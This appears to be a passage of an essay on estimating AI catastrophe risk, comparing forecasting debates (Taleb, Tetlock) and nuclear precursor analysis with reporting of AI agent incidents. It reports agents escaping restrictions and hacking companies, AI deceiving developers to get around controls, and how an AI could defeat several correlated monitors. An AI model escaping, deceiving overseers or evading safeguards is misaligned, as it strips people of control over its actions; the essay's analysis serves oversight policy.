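Confident reassurance deserves the same scrutiny. After a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee said on television that humanity might not be here in five years, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Survival until 2030 would be only weak evidence that Marcus was right to be so confident, for the same reason that a few years without a takeover barely help distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

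A more useful test is whether each side has named an observation that would change its mind.

| Who | What would count against their view | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan | A discontinuity, such as AI that automates AI research | AI does a growing share of the research; no agreed test for when this becomes a discontinuity |
| Barnett and colleagues | Evidence from existing AI of alien or secretly hostile motives | Agents have escaped and hacked companies, but their motives are disputed |
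| S.K., defending the book | Proof that superintelligence is impossible, or that safety methods tested on weak AI also work on much stronger AI | Neither exists |

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people worried about doom should seriously reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels "basically like" it did in June 2025. Valentine admitted that this was hard to define and asked for suggestions. After the mathematics and the escapes of 2026, few worried people are likely to think this condition has been met. But the test concerns how fast AI is changing, and rapid change wouldn't show that the changes are leading to extinction.

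None of these conditions has a fixed threshold, and their wording lets each side explain away an awkward result. Barnett and colleagues could classify almost any misbehaviour as human. S.K.'s second condition may be impossible to meet safely, because the only conclusive test would involve building the stronger AI.

### Taleb and the size of the loss

Nassim Taleb objects that the yes-or-no questions in forecasting tournaments treat all events of one kind as equal, when a few extreme cases may cause nearly all the harm. Statisticians call such losses fat-tailed. His objection would apply even if everyone stated clear conditions.

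Suppose that two regions each have a 10% chance of war every year. In one, every war kills 10,000 people. In the other, 99% of wars kill 10,000 people and 1% kill 100 million, so the average war kills about a million. A forecaster who says 10% for both will be perfectly calibrated, but the expected death toll is about 100 times higher in the second region.

Because of the same problem, the forecaster with the better score can be the worse guide. Suppose A and B each answer 99 ordinary questions and one about a catastrophe whose true chance is 2%. The catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the government can prevent it for $10 billion, so prevention is worthwhile if the chance is above 1%.

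| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score on ordinary questions | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Stated chance of catastrophe | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected Brier score on the catastrophe | 0.01996 | 0.01960 |
| Expected average over all 100 questions | 0.149 | 0.198 |
| What a government that follows the forecast does | Nothing | Pays for prevention |
| Expected cost | $20 billion | $10 billion |

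A has a much better record, but following A costs twice as much. B's advantage on the question that matters, whether the catastrophe will happen, is too small to notice in the average score. The catastrophe doesn't happen in 98 cases out of 100, and in those cases A scores better on that question too.

Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. American intelligence agencies had sponsored them to improve answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events with roughly a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 questions over four years, the superforecasting programme's Brier scores, which measure forecast error, were 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group and other competitors.

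They conceded that the methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. But they argued that Taleb also needs probabilities. He accepts that some warnings are frivolous, and someone has to decide which ones. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

Tetlock and colleagues therefore argue that forecasters should get better at telling real threats from false ones, while politicians should decide how many false alarms to accept. In a rough model of the tournaments, a government that wanted to catch 84% of real threats would get false alarms in 50% of harmless cases if it used superforecasters and 67% if it used ordinary forecasters. Taleb's concern about extreme losses is a reason to accept more false alarms, but better forecasters still save money by raising fewer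 of them.

They also ask what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. If preparing had cost 5% of the loss it would prevent, the president should have prepared at 10% but not at 1%.

For the same reason, disagreement about AI matters for only some policies. If a policy is worth its cost whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, the median superforecaster's 0.38% and the median AI expert's 3% both justify it. If the threshold is 10%, neither does. Which group is right matters only when the threshold is between 0.38% and 3%. Most policies would only reduce the risk, and one that removed a tenth of it would have a threshold ten times as high as one that eliminated it at the same cost.

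The probability of catastrophe that would justify a policy is also uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who count all future generations can make the loss from extinction so large that any probability justifies any policy. Even counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. One of their readers pointed out that nobody can say what the risk would be without a policy, because companies already try to make AI controllable so they can sell it. Policymakers can't tell from the probability of catastrophe alone how much a law would change it.

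Taleb is right that a good Brier score doesn't qualify someone to advise on extinction, and Tetlock is right that officials who refuse to use probabilities will still rely on unstated ones. A rough range of probabilities is enough for deciding on precautions with small downsides, but not for a decision with downsides as large as halting AI development, unless the whole range lies on one side of the probability at which a halt becomes worthwhile.

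### How nuclear regulators learn from near misses

Nuclear regulators also deal with accidents too rare for their probability to be estimated by counting them. Since 1979, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied precursors, events in which some of a reactor's safeguards failed but others prevented an accident. For each event, analysts calculate the chance that it would have led to damage to the reactor's core.

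Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The core is safe unless three more things go wrong. With invented figures:

| Remaining safeguard | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Second generator | 5% |
| Pump that runs on the reactor's own steam | 10% |
| Crew restores power in time | 20% |

The conditional probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. The commission calls an event a precursor if this probability is above one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is one in 1,000 or more. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

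Adding up such figures gives an accident rate even if no accident has happened. Suppose that 100 reactors run for ten years and have one precursor with a 6 in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident, ten with a 1 in 1,000 chance and 100 with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The total is 0.006 + 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.017 expected accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every 59,000 reactor-years. Without the precursor data, the lack of accidents would show only that the rate was probably below 3 in 1,000 reactor-years.

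Precursors can also reveal a specific weakness. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, causing the operators to misjudge how much water was in the reactor, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about half of the core.

The method depends on knowing how failures are connected. If a flood disables the first generator, the second may have a 60% chance of failing instead of 5%, which raises the chance of core damage from 0.1% to 1.2%.

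### Whether AI incidents could serve the same purpose

AI companies now have near misses to study. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported that month. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027.

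An AI version of the calculation might start with an agent escaping its restrictions. Suppose automatic monitors stop 90 of 100 escapes within an hour, and staff stop nine of the remaining ten within a day. An escape then has about a 1% chance of outlasting both safeguards. It would be useful to know whether this measured figure was rising or falling from one model to the next.

To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, analysts must multiply the chance that an AI escapes by the chance that an escaped AI would cause one. For current AI, someone might put the second chance at one in a million. With a 1% chance of escape, the overall chance is then one in 100 million. For a superintelligent AI with hostile goals, someone else might say 50%, which makes the overall chance one in 200 at the same escape rate. No incident so far can settle the 50% estimate. Nuclear engineers know how a core melts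 and can test the parts, but nobody has a tested account of how an AI would take over.

AI also changes much faster than reactors do. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that a trend based on deaths caused by AI would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people fear. The same problem applies to escapes, because a safeguard that stops 90% of them this year may stop far fewer when the next model arrives.

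An AI may also defeat several safeguards for the same reason. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But an AI capable of deceiving the first may have an 80% chance of deceiving each of the others, in which case all three fail together 6.4% of the time. Floods also cause linked failures, but an AI could deliberately search for weaknesses.

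A simpler defect of the published cases is that nobody outside the company knows how many it could have reported, or how many agent runs they came from. Nineteen cases in 10,000 runs would be about one in 500, while 19 in 10 million would be about one in 500,000. A rising count could also mean better monitoring, because a company that searches harder will find more cases. The American reactor programme avoids much of this problem because operators must report specified failures and the regulator knows how long every reactor has run.

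The state laws only partly fill the gap. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe. It also includes an AI that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped, did no harm and stopped when told to might not qualify, although precursor analysis depends on such events.

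Regulators could ask developers to report every escape above a low threshold, the total number of agent runs, and how long each safeguard took to work. They could then set limits without agreeing on the chance of extinction, for example by requiring a developer to suspend a model if more than 2% of its escapes lasted longer than an hour. Regulators would still need inspectors, because a developer could meet such a limit by failing to notice the longest escapes.
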